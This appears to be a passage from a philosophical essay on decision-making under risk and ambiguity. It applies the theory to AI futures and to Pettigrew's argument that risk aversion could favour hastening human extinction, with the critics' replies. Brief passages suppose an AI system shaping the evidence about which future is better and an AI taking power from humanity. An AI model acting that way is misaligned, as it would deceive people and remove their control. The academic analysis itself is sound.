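So far, the single ruler's character has been certain. Suppose instead that there is some chance that the order turns into lasting suffering, and that nobody can say more than that the chance lies between 0 and 30%. If the chance is q, the order's expected value is

10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q,

which ranges from 10 down to −23. A chooser who looks at the lowest expected value now compares −23 with −4 and switches to the volatile world. The switch happens as soon as the top of the range passes about 13%. With a range up to 30%, the volatile world has the higher score at every α.

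Adding a chance of suffering also makes the order worse on average, which accounts for part of this change. To separate that effect from the effect of ambiguity, suppose life under a benign version of the order is worth 29.4 instead of 10. The expected value at the middle of the range, where q is 15%, is then 10 again. But the lowest expected value is −9.4, which is still below the volatile world's −4, so not knowing how the ruler will behave is enough on its own to make the most ambiguity-averse chooser switch to the volatile world.

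Ambiguity aversion therefore depends on whether the probabilities are known, not on how widely the outcomes vary. If everyone knew that the volatile world's original odds were right, all three rules would value it at 15, despite its wide spread of outcomes, and even the most ambiguity-averse person would choose it over a sure 10. Similarly, if the steady order had a known even chance of being worth 40 or −20, all three rules would still value it at 10.

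An ambiguity-averse person therefore has to ask which future's odds are harder to estimate. A world of many AI systems seems harder because it could unfold in more ways. But in a world ruled by one system, the outcome depends on that system's aims, and if nobody can inspect them, the range of plausible odds could be even wider.

### Sure gains, insurance and lottery tickets

The difference between risk and ambiguity also affects how people should spend money to reduce catastrophic risks. Buchak compares three programmes with the same average benefit. In the example, the world as it stands has a small chance of a very bad event (worth −100) and a small chance of a very good one (worth 100), and its value is otherwise 0.

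A steady programme, such as supplying malaria nets, adds slightly more than 1 unit of value if neither extreme event happens. "Existential insurance", such as a campaign against nuclear weapons, makes the very bad event one percentage point less likely. An "existential lottery ticket", such as a plan to colonise Mars, makes the very good event one percentage point more likely. Each option adds 1 unit of expected value, so an expected utility maximiser has no preference among them.

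To quantify the other attitudes, suppose each extreme event has a 10% chance of happening. For the ambiguity-averse chooser in the table, the two existential programmes might change that chance by zero to two percentage points.

| Chooser | Steady programme | Existential insurance | Existential lottery ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility maximiser | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Risk-avoidant, k = 2 | 1.00 | 1.81 | 0.21 |
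| Ambiguity-averse, α = 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.11 |

The risk-avoidant chooser prefers insurance because it helps in the worst cases, where extra value counts most. The risk-seeking chooser prefers the lottery ticket. As Buchak points out, neither ranks the steady programme first. Only ambiguity aversion can put it first, and strong feelings about risk may still outweigh that aversion. If the chooser in the last row had an α of 0.3, insurance would score highest, at 1.09.

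The result is surprising because people often defend spending on malaria nets as the less risky choice. If the average benefits are equal, a better defence is that we know more about what the nets will do. Buchak mentions an exception for extreme risk-avoidance. A programme that added 1 unit in every circumstance, including the very bad event, could be better than insurance that left some chance of that event. With the odds used here, this requires a k above about 37. Someone that cautious would risk $100 on a coin toss only if they could win more than $13 trillion.

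In the original AI example, risk-avoidance and ambiguity aversion both favour the steady order, because it is the sure option and protects against extinction and lasting suffering. They can conflict over a safety measure whose effect is uncertain. Risk-avoidance favours paying for the measure if it might prevent the worst outcomes, while ambiguity aversion favours spending the money on something better understood.

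Splitting the money between programmes can reduce the ambiguity. Suppose one safety programme works well only if AI is a controllable tool, and another works well only if it is an uncontrollable agent. Each $100 given to a programme adds 2 units of value if its assumption is right and 1 unit if it is wrong. If the chance that AI is a tool could be anywhere from 25% to 75%, giving $200 to one programme has an expected benefit of between 2.5 and 3.5 units. Giving $100 to each has an expected benefit of exactly 3 units, whatever the chance. Buchak shows that an ambiguity-averse donor has this reason to split only when a low probability for one programme goes with a high probability for the other. If both could be low together, splitting would not remove any ambiguity.

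### Inconsistency over time

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only because people make them once, with nothing to learn along the way. Suppose someone bets on "black or yellow" and, before the bet becomes final, the organiser offers to say whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't yellow, the person may switch from black to red.

Once yellow is ruled out, the chance of red is between one third and 1, and the chance of black is between zero and two thirds. A person who judges bets by their lowest expected payoff now prefers red and abandons the original plan. Someone who foresees this switch knows that hearing the announcement amounts to holding the bet on "red or yellow", which has a lowest expected payoff of $33.33 instead of $66.67. That person would pay up to $33.33 to avoid hearing the announcement.

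The alternative is to stick to the plan, but that can mean committing the sunk-cost fallacy. In an example from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, a person first decides whether to pay a fee that adds a prize on one colour. The person then learns whether that colour was drawn and, if it wasn't, bets on one of the other two. In Ellsberg's urn, someone who paid for a prize on yellow would bet on black, and someone who didn't pay would bet on red. When they bet, both face the same choice, because the fee is already spent and the yellow prize can no longer be won. They bet differently only because one of them paid the fee.

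Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that these results reflect basic trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. Before the announcement, any shortage of black balls in the urn means more yellow ones, so the two colours together have known odds. The announcement removes this hedge and leaves the person with an ambiguous bet on black. Someone who valued the hedge therefore has a reason to refuse the information, but this is less convincing as a defence of sticking to black after the yellow prize has gone.

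Al-Najjar and Weinstein think Ellsberg's choices come from a habit that serves people well elsewhere. It is sensible to distrust a bet with hidden odds when an opponent can influence them, and people apply the same caution to an urn that nobody has tampered with. If that is right, the choice between AI futures may be more like a bet against an opponent than a draw from the urn. An AI system that gains from one of the two futures could shape the evidence about it, and distrusting poorly understood odds would then be sensible.

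### Which probabilities belong in the set

The lowest and highest expected values depend on which sets of odds the chooser considers. Suppose someone adds a third set for the volatile world, with a 1% chance of recovery and a 30% chance of lasting suffering. The volatile world's value under the lowest-value rule would fall from −4 to −29, however implausible the new odds are. Under the rule that uses α, a chooser would then need an α of at least 0.62 to accept the volatile world, so even some people who like ambiguity would refuse it.

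Experts disagree about which estimates are credible, and no accepted test would settle whether Yampolskiy's 99.9% qualifies, so a defender can't easily solve the problem by admitting only credible candidates to the set. The smooth model handles the problem better because it can give a doubtful candidate a small weight. At θ = 0.02, the original two candidates give the volatile world a certainty equivalent of 11.5. Adding the third with a weight of 2% lowers this to 10.2, and the chooser still accepts. But the chooser has to say how plausible each candidate is, which may be as hard as choosing one set of odds.

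The right odds may also be missing from the set, a problem economists call misspecification. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) separates the fear of misspecification from uncertainty about which candidate is right. One way to guard against misspecification is to consider odds outside the set but give them less weight the further they are from a candidate.

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's version of this method is a special case of the framework used by Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*. With one candidate p, it scores an option by

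V = min [EU_q + λD(q, p)], for all possible odds q.

D is relative entropy, which measures how far apart two sets of odds are and is zero when they are identical. The number λ sets how much the chooser trusts p, and a lower λ means less trust. If p is the original odds for the volatile world and λ is 100, the score is lowest when the odds are about 8% for recovery and about 14% for lasting suffering. The expected value under those odds is −6.5, and the distance term adds 10.6, so the score is 4.1.

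Exponential utility with a = 0.01 gave the same certainty equivalent, and the match is exact for any gamble when λ equals 1/a. So a person who distrusts the odds and a person who values further improvements less and less can make identical choices for different reasons. Evidence about the odds could reassure the first person, but it wouldn't change how the second values outcomes.

### The case for one averaged probability

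A Bayesian, who represents beliefs with a single probability function and updates it on evidence, would avoid these problems by averaging the candidates. With equal weights, the volatile world is worth 15, so the Bayesian enters it. A Bayesian never pays to avoid free information and never bases a decision on a sunk cost. Al-Najjar and Weinstein also argue that beliefs should change only in response to facts. A Bayesian's probabilities meet this standard, but it is difficult to guarantee that sets of probabilities do.

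A Bayesian and an ambiguity-averse chooser can make the same cautious choice. The Bayesian refuses the volatile world if they think the pessimistic odds are more than 63% likely to be right, and the ambiguity-averse chooser refuses it if their α is below 0.37. The difference appears when the options change, because the Bayesian uses the same weights for every option, while the ambiguity-averse chooser looks for the worst case of each option separately. In Ellsberg's urn, the ambiguity-averse chooser assumes there are few black balls when considering a bet on black and few yellow balls when considering a bet on "red or yellow", even though both can't be true of the same urn.

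Critics object that an average hides how little anyone knows. A 20% probability based on a thousand past cases looks the same as one reached by averaging two guesses. A Bayesian can answer that one new case would barely move the first figure but might greatly change the second. This answer is good when people can learn before they choose, but weaker when they choose only once and can't reverse the choice, since any evidence that arrives afterwards comes too late.

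Averaging has a different problem when a planner must choose for people who disagree. Mudekereza opens with experts' conflicting predictions about AI and studies a planner who adds up people's utilities but worries that their beliefs are wrong. When the options involve only outcomes on which people's tastes agree, the planner also respects any preference that everyone shares whichever of the probabilities they consider possible is right. Mudekereza proves that such a planner always adopts one person's belief for the whole society rather than blending people's beliefs.

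In the running example, that planner would use either the pessimistic odds and refuse the volatile world, or the optimistic odds and accept it. The planner would never use the middle figure of 15, because they treat a blend of two models as a "statistical artifact" with less claim to be true than either model alone. A Bayesian has no such objection to blends, so the theorem shows only that averaging conflicts with this way of guarding against false beliefs, not that averaging is a mistake. In *Robust Aggregation of Preferences*, a later version of the paper, Mudekereza states more explicitly that the result depends on several requirements and on a planner who puts robustness first.

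A planner can again average people's beliefs under a different rule for respecting shared preferences, provided that people's tastes differ and the sets of probabilities they consider plausible overlap. If each person's set also consists of the probability models close to the one they prefer, the planner's belief is a weighted average of the preferred models. People with smaller sets get more weight because the planner takes a small set as a sign of confidence. For AI, this would give an expert who is sure of 99.9% more weight than one who gives a wide range, although confidence is poor evidence of accuracy on a question with no track record. The conditions for averaging are not met if people who see AI as a tool and people who see it as an agent have no plausible odds in common.

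## The argument that risk aversion favours an earlier human extinction

When a gamble could end in something worse than extinction, a cautious enough chooser will prefer certain extinction to the gamble. In the running example, this happens once k exceeds about 1.58. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) applies the same reasoning to humanity's future as a whole.

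Pettigrew challenges longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future should be among our main priorities. Longtermists usually defend it by appealing to expected value, arguing that the future could contain so many good lives that even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction is worth more than the other things a donor could fund. Pettigrew argues that if longtermists adopt a moderately risk-averse rule and change nothing else, their own reasoning favours bringing extinction forward.

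In the version published in *The Monist* in 2024, Pettigrew presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as a case for hastening extinction. *Choosing a future for humanity*, a 2021 Cardiff University blog post with an early version of the argument, rejects the conclusion outright and sets the task of finding the mistake behind it.

The argument has four premises:

1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct decision theory recommends, using some attitudes that belong to the chooser and some that morality fixes.
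2. The correct decision theory is risk-weighted expected utility.
3. Choosers supply their own probabilities and their own attitude to risk, as long as both are reasonable, while morality supplies the values of the outcomes.
4. On present evidence, a moderately risk-averse chooser then gets the highest score by supporting an earlier extinction.

A second argument, addressed to everyone, uses an attitude to risk drawn from the people affected instead of the chooser's own. This raises the separate question of whose attitude should count.

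### Four futures and two charities

The fourth premise rests on a numerical model. Pettigrew measures value as total human pleasure minus total human pain. One unit is a year of human life at an extraordinarily high level of pleasure.

| Future | What happens | Value | Probability now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10 billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
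| Middling | Humanity lasts very long at a mediocre level, or less long at a higher one | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Early extinction | Humanity dies out within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | 10 billion people at a time suffer without relief for a billion years | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

Pettigrew treats the happy future as 100 times as likely as the miserable one because he grants the longtermist assumption that human well-being will keep rising, as it has over the past thousand years.

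A donor can keep the money or give it to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund works to prevent extinction, and the Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity. The Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Foundation raises it by the same amount. (The draft gives this figure as 1 in 10,000 in its text but uses 1 in 100,000 in its formulas.) When the Fund makes extinction less likely, the probabilities of the other three futures rise in proportion, each by about 0.001 per cent of its previous value.

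The following table shows what the Fund adds to the score of doing nothing, in millions of units.

| Source of the change | Expected utility | Risk-weighted, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Long happy future more likely | +1,010.1 | +4.8 |
| Middling future more likely | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| Long miserable future more likely | −10.1 | −15.2 |
| Total | +1,001.0 | −8.9 |

In expected utility, a donation to the Fund is worth about a billion years of wonderful life, while saving a hundred small children from a fatal illness would add only about 7,000 years of ordinary life. The longtermist therefore supports the Fund.

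The risk function r(p) = p^1.5 reverses the order. The happy future is the best outcome, so its weight is its probability raised to the power 1.5, which is about 1 in 32 million. The miserable future is the worst outcome, so its weight rises from 1 to 1.5 in 10 million. The miserable future now counts almost five times as much as the happy one, even though it is 100 times less likely. The Foundation's effect is equal and opposite to the Fund's, so the Foundation beats doing nothing by 8.9 million units.

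Pettigrew considers this level of caution moderate. His example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. With k = 1.5, she would consider an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none about as good as a certainty of seeing 35. On the coin toss from earlier sections, she would risk $100 only if she could win at least $183. The order of the two charities reverses at a slightly lower k of about 1.41, at which the required win on the coin toss is $166.

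### The premises about choice and morality

A defender of expected utility will reject the second premise, and the conclusion is some reason to do so. Much of the support for Buchak's theory comes from the judgement that ordinary cautious choices, such as the Allais preferences, are reasonable. If the theory also implies that ordinary cautious people should work towards extinction, most of them will think it misdescribes their caution.

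In an earlier version of the argument, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) points out that longtermists are in a weak position to make this objection. It appeals to intuition, which they already dismiss when they ask people to give up near-certain benefits, such as protecting children from malaria, for a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Pettigrew says the simplest response is to accept the conclusion, and he has no argument against anyone who does.

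The first premise excludes moral rules that forbid an action whatever its consequences. A person who holds that nobody may work to end humanity can accept all the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion. Pettigrew replies, correctly, that such a rule won't persuade a utilitarian, but many longtermists are not strict utilitarians. He also considers a duty to past generations, who worked and made sacrifices on the understanding that humanity would go on. He thinks they wanted it to go on in a good state, so the duty would not forbid extinction that prevented universal misery. But extinction would also prevent the happy future they hoped for, which in his model is 100 times as likely as the misery.

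One could also reject the third premise by accepting Buchak's theory for private choices but holding that morality requires risk neutrality. Pettigrew replies that consequentialism, the view that the best acts are those with the best results, ranks results but does not settle how to pursue them under uncertainty. This makes risk aversion compatible with consequentialism but does not show that morality must allow it.

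Buchak reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from the same theory. According to Pettigrew's earlier draft, Buchak argued in a 2019 lecture that we ought to avert extinction rather than improve people's health now, if we must choose. This is probably because, as with existential insurance, giving extra weight to the worst outcome favours preventing extinction if nothing can be worse. Pettigrew's model instead gives the extra weight to a future much worse than extinction, without which no degree of risk aversion could favour extinction.

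### How good the other futures are

Counting the pleasure and pain of animals or digital minds doesn't help the longtermist much. If counting them multiplies all the values by the same number, the ranking of the charities doesn't change. It may even make the future look worse, since the welfare of livestock has fallen sharply while their numbers have grown.

A more promising idea is that art, science and other achievements make the happy future better without making the miserable one worse. Pettigrew finds that the Foundation still ranks first at k = 1.5 unless these goods multiply the value of the happy future by more than about 2.5, and at k = 1.6 unless they multiply it by more than about 8. Calculating directly from his formulas gives slightly higher limits of 2.9 and 9. At k = 2 these goods would have to make the happy future about 900 times better to change the result, so a very cautious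 chooser can ignore the point.

Pettigrew doubts that the existence of humans, or of any beings who can think and act morally, is also good in itself. He thinks we value human existence for what people can do with it, such as loving each other and making discoveries, and people in the miserable future never do those things. Most people want humanity to survive, but not under all conditions, so satisfying people's preferences would not improve the miserable future either.

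These replies concern the two extreme futures, but the model is much more sensitive to the value of the middling one, because that future has a probability of 99% and even a cautious chooser gives it nearly full weight. The model values it at 10^11, which is equal to ten years of wonderful life for 10 billion people. By Pettigrew's formulas, raising the ten years to 70 is enough to make the Fund the better choice at k = 1.5, and raising them to about 102 is enough at k = 2.

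If the middling future lasts a billion years with 10 billion people alive at a time, a total value of 10^11 makes an average year of life worth one hundred-millionth of a wonderful year, which is almost no better than nothing. Suppose human existence adds one ten-millionth of a wonderful year's value to every year that someone lives. The Fund is then the better choice at every k up to about 9. Pettigrew's doubts about the value of mere existence don't resolve this problem, because people in a mediocre future still love each other and discover things. His earlier draft gives the middling future a value of 10^13, which would make the Fund the better choice at any plausible k if the rest of the later model stayed the same.

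Changing the values can also strengthen the case for earlier extinction. In the model, the worst suffering is only as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. Pettigrew notes in the earlier draft that some people think pain has a wider range than pleasure. If the miserable future were more than about 100 times as bad as the happy one is good, even an expected utility maximiser would support the Foundation.

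### How likely the other futures are

Pettigrew's figure of 1 in 100 for extinction this century is deliberately low. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk at 1 in 6, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus put it at 1 in 50 in August 2022. Pettigrew finds that for any k of 1.5 or more, the Foundation is a better choice than the Fund whatever the risk of extinction. The result also holds when he makes the charities' effect on that risk much larger or smaller.

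The argument is less secure if some of the money goes towards improving the future, which Pettigrew lets both charities do. In his test, each makes the happy future about twice as likely and the miserable one about n times less likely, if humanity survives. At k = 1.5, the Fund ranks above the Foundation once n is slightly more than 1. At k = 1.7, the Foundation ranks higher until n is nearly 5, and at k = 2 it still ranks higher at n = 9. A small difference in risk aversion therefore changes which charity ranks higher, and nobody can measure a person's k to one decimal place.

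The probability of the happy future also matters, and not only in comparison with the probability of the miserable one. To see why, ignore the middling future and let H and M be the probabilities of the happy and miserable futures. If both probabilities rise by the same small percentage, the weight on the happy future rises in proportion to H^k and the weight on the miserable one in proportion to M. Preventing extinction is then the better choice as long as H^k is greater than M, which means that

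k < ln(M)/ln(H).

In every row of the following table, the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. The first row includes the small effect of the middling future, which is negligible in the other rows.

| Chance of the happy future | Chance of the miserable future | Extinction favoured when k exceeds | Equivalent demand on a $100 coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.41 | $166 |
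| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.67 | $217 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.00 | $700 |

Pettigrew's conclusion depends on a long and happy future being very unlikely, because a convex risk function shrinks small chances of good outcomes proportionally far more than large ones. A longtermist who thinks humanity has a one in ten chance of such a future can therefore be quite risk-averse and still want to prevent extinction.

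In the model, preventing extinction raises the chance of misery only in proportion to how likely misery already was. In an earlier draft, Pettigrew assumed more pessimistically that the Fund adds one unit of probability to the miserable future for every three it adds to the happy one, although the miserable future starts out a thousand times less likely. He reasoned that work on making a technology safe can also reveal how to misuse it. For example, virologists who make a virus more dangerous to prepare for its natural mutations risk letting it escape from the laboratory. With these figures, the Foundation ranks first and the Fund last at any k above about 1.08, which corresponds to demanding $111 on the coin toss.

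The two drafts reach the same conclusion from different assumptions. The later draft assumes that the typical future is worth almost nothing, while the earlier one assumes that efforts to save humanity greatly increase the risk of lasting misery. This assumption about misery is more plausible for some projects than for others. An asteroid defence would be of little use to a would-be tyrant, but research on controlling AI systems might help a small group to control everyone else. If a project raised the chances of the happy and miserable futures by equal amounts, as the Cardiff University post suggests some might, even the expected utility case for it would disappear.

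### Reducing the risk of misery directly

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) object that Pettigrew gives his donor too few options. Even if avoiding a miserable future matters more than anything else, extinction is only one way to avoid it. Donors could instead work against what might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarian rule, war, poverty and factory farming.

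For the same reduction in the chance of misery, moving probability from the miserable future to the middling or happy one is better than moving it to extinction, at every level of risk aversion. It gives at least as high a chance of exceeding any given level of value, and a higher chance of exceeding some levels, which decision theorists call stochastic dominance. Under Buchak's theory, a dominated option never ranks above the option that dominates it.

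Direct work could score as well as the Foundation while reducing the chance of misery by less. In Pettigrew's model, the Foundation lowers the chance of misery by about one in a trillion and raises the chance of extinction by ten million times as much. This makes good futures less likely, which offsets much of the gain from reducing misery. At k = 1.5, a charity that didn't affect extinction would score equally well if it reduced the chance of misery by 59% as much as the Foundation does. At k = 2, it would need to reduce it by 90% as much.

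The comparison could still favour extinction if direct work achieved very little. The strongest reason to think it would, which Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention, is that threats such as totalitarianism can return. A reform would have to last a billion years to give the protection that extinction gives at once. But direct work would probably also benefit people alive today, which makes it safer for donors who are unsure about the whole calculation and easier to find support for.

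Longtermists may already be moving in this direction. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) has the impression that they now pay more attention to AI risks other than extinction. Hutchinson's possible causes include the speed of AI progress, worries about American government and more hope of giving AI systems good aims. None of these is risk aversion, but the shift suggests that donors who fear a bad long future have alternatives to supporting a Quiet End Foundation.

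Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that any such foundation could do what Pettigrew's model assumes. People want children, so voluntary extinction is very unlikely. Even Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, concedes that voluntary extinction would need everyone's cooperation and no accidents. The realistic routes to extinction are disasters such as extreme climate change, a war between great powers or a hostile AI, and these could easily leave survivors in a much worse world. For example, an AI system might take away humanity's power without killing everyone, producing something like the steady bleak order.

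In the model, a tiny added risk of a long miserable future is enough to defeat the argument. At k = 1.5, the Foundation's advantage disappears if its work raises the probability of such a future by just one 17-millionth as much as it raises the probability of extinction. At k = 2, the threshold is one 11-millionth. No real catastrophe comes close to assuring extinction with so little risk of a long miserable future. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that attempts to act on the argument would probably involve violence, and they consider the idea dangerous as well as mistaken.

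Their objection defeats the practical recommendation, but it doesn't show that extinction would be worse than the future we face. They explicitly leave open that an earlier extinction might be better than a later one if those were the only options. They also accept that Buchak's theory weakens one reason for delay, the hope of preventing disasters on other planets. So Pettigrew's challenge still stands as a claim about how a cautious chooser ranks possible futures, provided the chooser accepts his values and probabilities.

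### When extinction is a possible result and not an option

In the choice between the two AI futures, extinction is a possible result of the volatile world, but it is not itself an option. A chooser with k = 2 ranks certain extinction above the volatile world, but this doesn't affect the decision. If the steady order is worth −10, that chooser still picks the volatile world, though both options rank below certain extinction.

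A person can also rank extinction above a gamble without wanting to make extinction more likely within it. Suppose people already in the volatile world can cut the chance of extinction from 75% to 70%, and the other outcomes become proportionally more likely, so recovery rises to 24% and lasting suffering to 6%.

| k | Certain extinction | Volatile world, 75% extinction | Volatile world, 70% extinction |
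|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.54 | 2.89 |
| 1.7 | 0 | −1.87 | −1.15 |
| 2 | 0 | −5.75 | −5.88 |

At k = 1.7, the chooser would rather have certain extinction than either version of the volatile world, but still supports the cut. The cut stops being an improvement only when k reaches about 1.95. This gap exists because a convex risk function gives each extra point of probability for recovery more weight than the one before. If a safety measure turned extinction into recovery without adding any suffering, it would be an improvement at every k.

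Pettigrew's argument limits how cautious a person can be in rejecting the volatile world without also preferring certain extinction to it. If the steady order is worth 10, someone with a k between 1.15 and 1.58 prefers the steady order to the volatile world, and the volatile world to extinction. Above 1.58, they would prefer extinction to the volatile world. Concave utility leaves a similar range.

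A person with a k of 2 could add a moral rule against ever choosing extinction, but would still have to judge certain extinction better than a world with a one in five chance of recovery. Anyone who finds that unbelievable has a reason to lower k, or to reconsider how bad the worst future is, before using the same figures to choose between the two AI futures.

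## Whose attitude to risk should guide a choice for everyone

People with different attitudes to risk can disagree about the volatile world, but their society can make only one choice, and nobody can opt out of the result. Pettigrew's second argument for an earlier extinction therefore uses an attitude to risk drawn from the people the choice affects.

### Defaulting to caution

The idea comes from Buchak's Risk Principle, which covers choices that one person makes for another. A chooser who knows the other person's attitude to risk should use it, and one who doesn't should assume "the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason". Buchak adds "within reason" because a coherent attitude can still be unreasonable, such as minding pain on every day except Tuesday.

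Mogensen (2024) reports in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak sets a rough limit on risk aversion, where a person may reasonably care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possible results as about the better half. At that limit, a 50% chance of a gain gets a weight of one sixth, which corresponds to a k of about 2.58. Such a person would risk $100 on a coin toss only if they could win at least $500. With this k, the volatile world scores −10.9, so the default favours the steady order even if life under it is worth −10.

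Buchak defends the default by contrasting attitudes to risk with tastes in ice cream. If most people prefer chocolate, that is reason enough to buy it for an acquaintance, even though many prefer vanilla. But if most people would take a certain risk and a sizable minority would not, the majority's view doesn't justify taking it for the acquaintance, because the chooser should do what nobody could fault. Since nobody knows future people's attitudes to risk, Buchak concludes that decisions that mainly affect them, such as climate policy, should be very cautious.

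Pettigrew thinks the Risk Principle goes too far. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the acquaintance would refuse the risk. The principle still requires the chooser to refuse it, but even if the acquaintance would have refused, they could hardly complain about a decision based on such good evidence. Pettigrew thinks the chooser should weight each attitude the acquaintance might have in proportion to the evidence for it, and then give the cautious ones some extra weight.

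Pettigrew's version also applies to groups. In one example, eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous stretch of a mountain. If the leader goes on and slips, all of them will fall and be seriously injured. They agree on the odds and on how good or bad each result would be, but three would rather descend and five would rather continue. The weather is changing, and the leader has no time to consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should descend, which suggests that when a choice could harm cautious people, their attitudes to risk should get more weight than their numbers alone would give them.

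He doesn't give them a veto, so a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable people think the danger outweighs the benefit. The extra weight also doesn't apply when nobody could be harmed. For example, someone choosing a holiday for two may pick a city that will be either good or wonderful over one that will certainly be very good, even if the other traveller is cautious.

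Pettigrew leaves open how to combine people's attitudes to risk, but suggests a weighted average of their risk functions as one possibility. In an invented example, the summit is worth 100, a safe descent 50 and injury 0, and the chance of reaching the summit is 60%. Five climbers are risk-neutral and score the climb at 60, and the other three have a k of 2 and score it at 36. The plain average is 51, so the leader continues. If each cautious climber counts twice, the average falls to 46.9 and she descends.

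In the running example, a risk-averse minority can change the choice to the steady order even if everyone's score counts equally. A risk-neutral person scores the volatile world at 15, and a person with a k of 2 scores it at −5.75. If everyone is one or the other, the average falls below the steady order's 10 once about 24% of people have a k of 2, or about 14% if their scores count twice.

### Does the argument for extinction apply to everyone?

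Pettigrew argues that the amended principle may require all donors, including those who don't mind risk, to favour the Quiet End Foundation over the Happy Future Fund. Experiments suggest that most people are risk-averse, and he expects future people to be too. An attitude to risk drawn from everyone the choice might affect would then also be cautious, perhaps cautious enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation. He claims only that this conclusion is plausible.

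But a weighted average of risk functions works against him. In his model of four possible futures, the Fund adds about 1,001 million units to a risk-neutral person's score and takes only 8.9 million from the score of someone with a k of 1.5. If 1% of people are risk-neutral and everyone else has a k of 1.5, the Fund still raises the average score. Even if each cautious person counts ten times, only about 8% of people need to be risk-neutral for the Fund to raise the average. The gap is large because a risk-neutral person gives the long happy future about 300 times as much weight as a person with a k of 1.5 does.

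Averaging the values of k would give a different answer. If half the population had a k of 1 and half a k of 2, the average would be 1.5, and the Foundation ranks first at that value. Pettigrew gives evidence that people are cautious, but the argument about a choice for everyone also needs a reason to prefer one method of combining their attitudes to risk over another, and he doesn't give one.

### Harm without consent

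Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that other people's attitudes to risk should count at all. On Buchak's theory, a risk attitude is a judgement about how to pursue one's goals under uncertainty, not part of what is good for a person. Someone who wants to help others can therefore respect their interests without adopting their judgements. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh allow exceptions for legal proxies and elected representatives. The second exception could apply to the choice between the two AI futures, since an elected government might well make it.

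They explain the climbers' case by a duty not to expose people to significant risks of harm without their consent. The leader should descend because the others have not agreed to the danger, whatever their risk functions are. The same duty explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the surgeon knows nothing about the patient's attitude to risk. It also explains why it is acceptable to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, since a losing ticket harms nobody. Pettigrew needs a special restriction to harmful choices to get the same result for the raffle ticket.

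Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim only that the duty fits common intuitions better than giving extra weight to the cautious does, not that the duty exists. A variation on the climb would help separate the two explanations. Suppose the leader knows that all eight would want to go on but can't ask them. She may continue if what matters is their attitudes, but not if she strictly needs their consent. Many people would probably let her continue, which gives the attitudes some role.

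The duty gives less guidance about AI than about mountain climbing. The climbers can descend and be no worse off than when they set out, but neither AI future offers people a way to be sure of ending up no worse off. So if nobody has consented to either future, the duty counts against both.

Giving cautious people extra weight also raises a fairness problem. A person who wanted the gamble can complain about losing a chance of recovery, just as a cautious person can complain about the danger. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe two rules that treat these complaints alike. The first uses the average of all reasonable attitudes, and the second ranks one option above another only if it ranks higher under every reasonable attitude. If the reasonable values of k run from 1 to 2.58, the second rule can't rank the two AI futures, whether the steady order is worth 10 or −10.

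### What Harsanyi's theorem requires

In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to make the question unnecessary. It assumes that each person and society rank prospects by expected utility, that everyone uses the same probabilities, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every person is. Given these assumptions, society's utility must be a weighted sum of individuals' utilities, plus a constant. Equal weights require a further assumption of impartiality.

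Under these conditions, society has no attitude to risk of its own. The shape of each person's utility function reflects their caution, and society adds up everyone's utilities. For a fixed group of people who share the same probabilities, the total is the same whether utilities are summed before or after taking expected values.

With a convex risk function, it matters whether we adjust for risk before or after adding up people's welfare. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two people gets 10 units of welfare, and both have a k of 2. Each person's prospect has a score of 2.5, for a sum of 5. But the total welfare is certain to be 10, so applying the same risk function to the total gives 10. A planner who wants to respect people's caution has to choose between adding up their individual scores and scoring the total.

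### Overriding a unanimous preference

Pettigrew scores the total, and discusses a case where this goes against what everyone wants. A fair coin determines the results of two options for Ann, who is risk-neutral, and Bob, who has a k of 1.4.

| | Ann | Bob | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A, heads | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Option A, tails | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Option B, heads | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Option B, tails | 1 | −8 | −7 |

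Ann prefers A, which is worth 2 to her on average, to B, which gives her 1. Bob also prefers A, because it leaves him at 0, while the gamble in B scores

−8 + 20 × 0.5^1.4 ≈ −0.42.

But B has the higher total whichever way the coin lands, so a planner who looks only at the total chooses B against the wishes of both.

Pettigrew replies that any plausible theory that ranks options by total welfare also picks B, so the problem isn't specific to risk-weighted utility. Such theories include the longtermist's rule of maximising expected total welfare. He blames the conflict on Ann and Bob's different attitudes to risk. Harsanyi's theorem can't resolve it, because Bob does not maximise expected utility.

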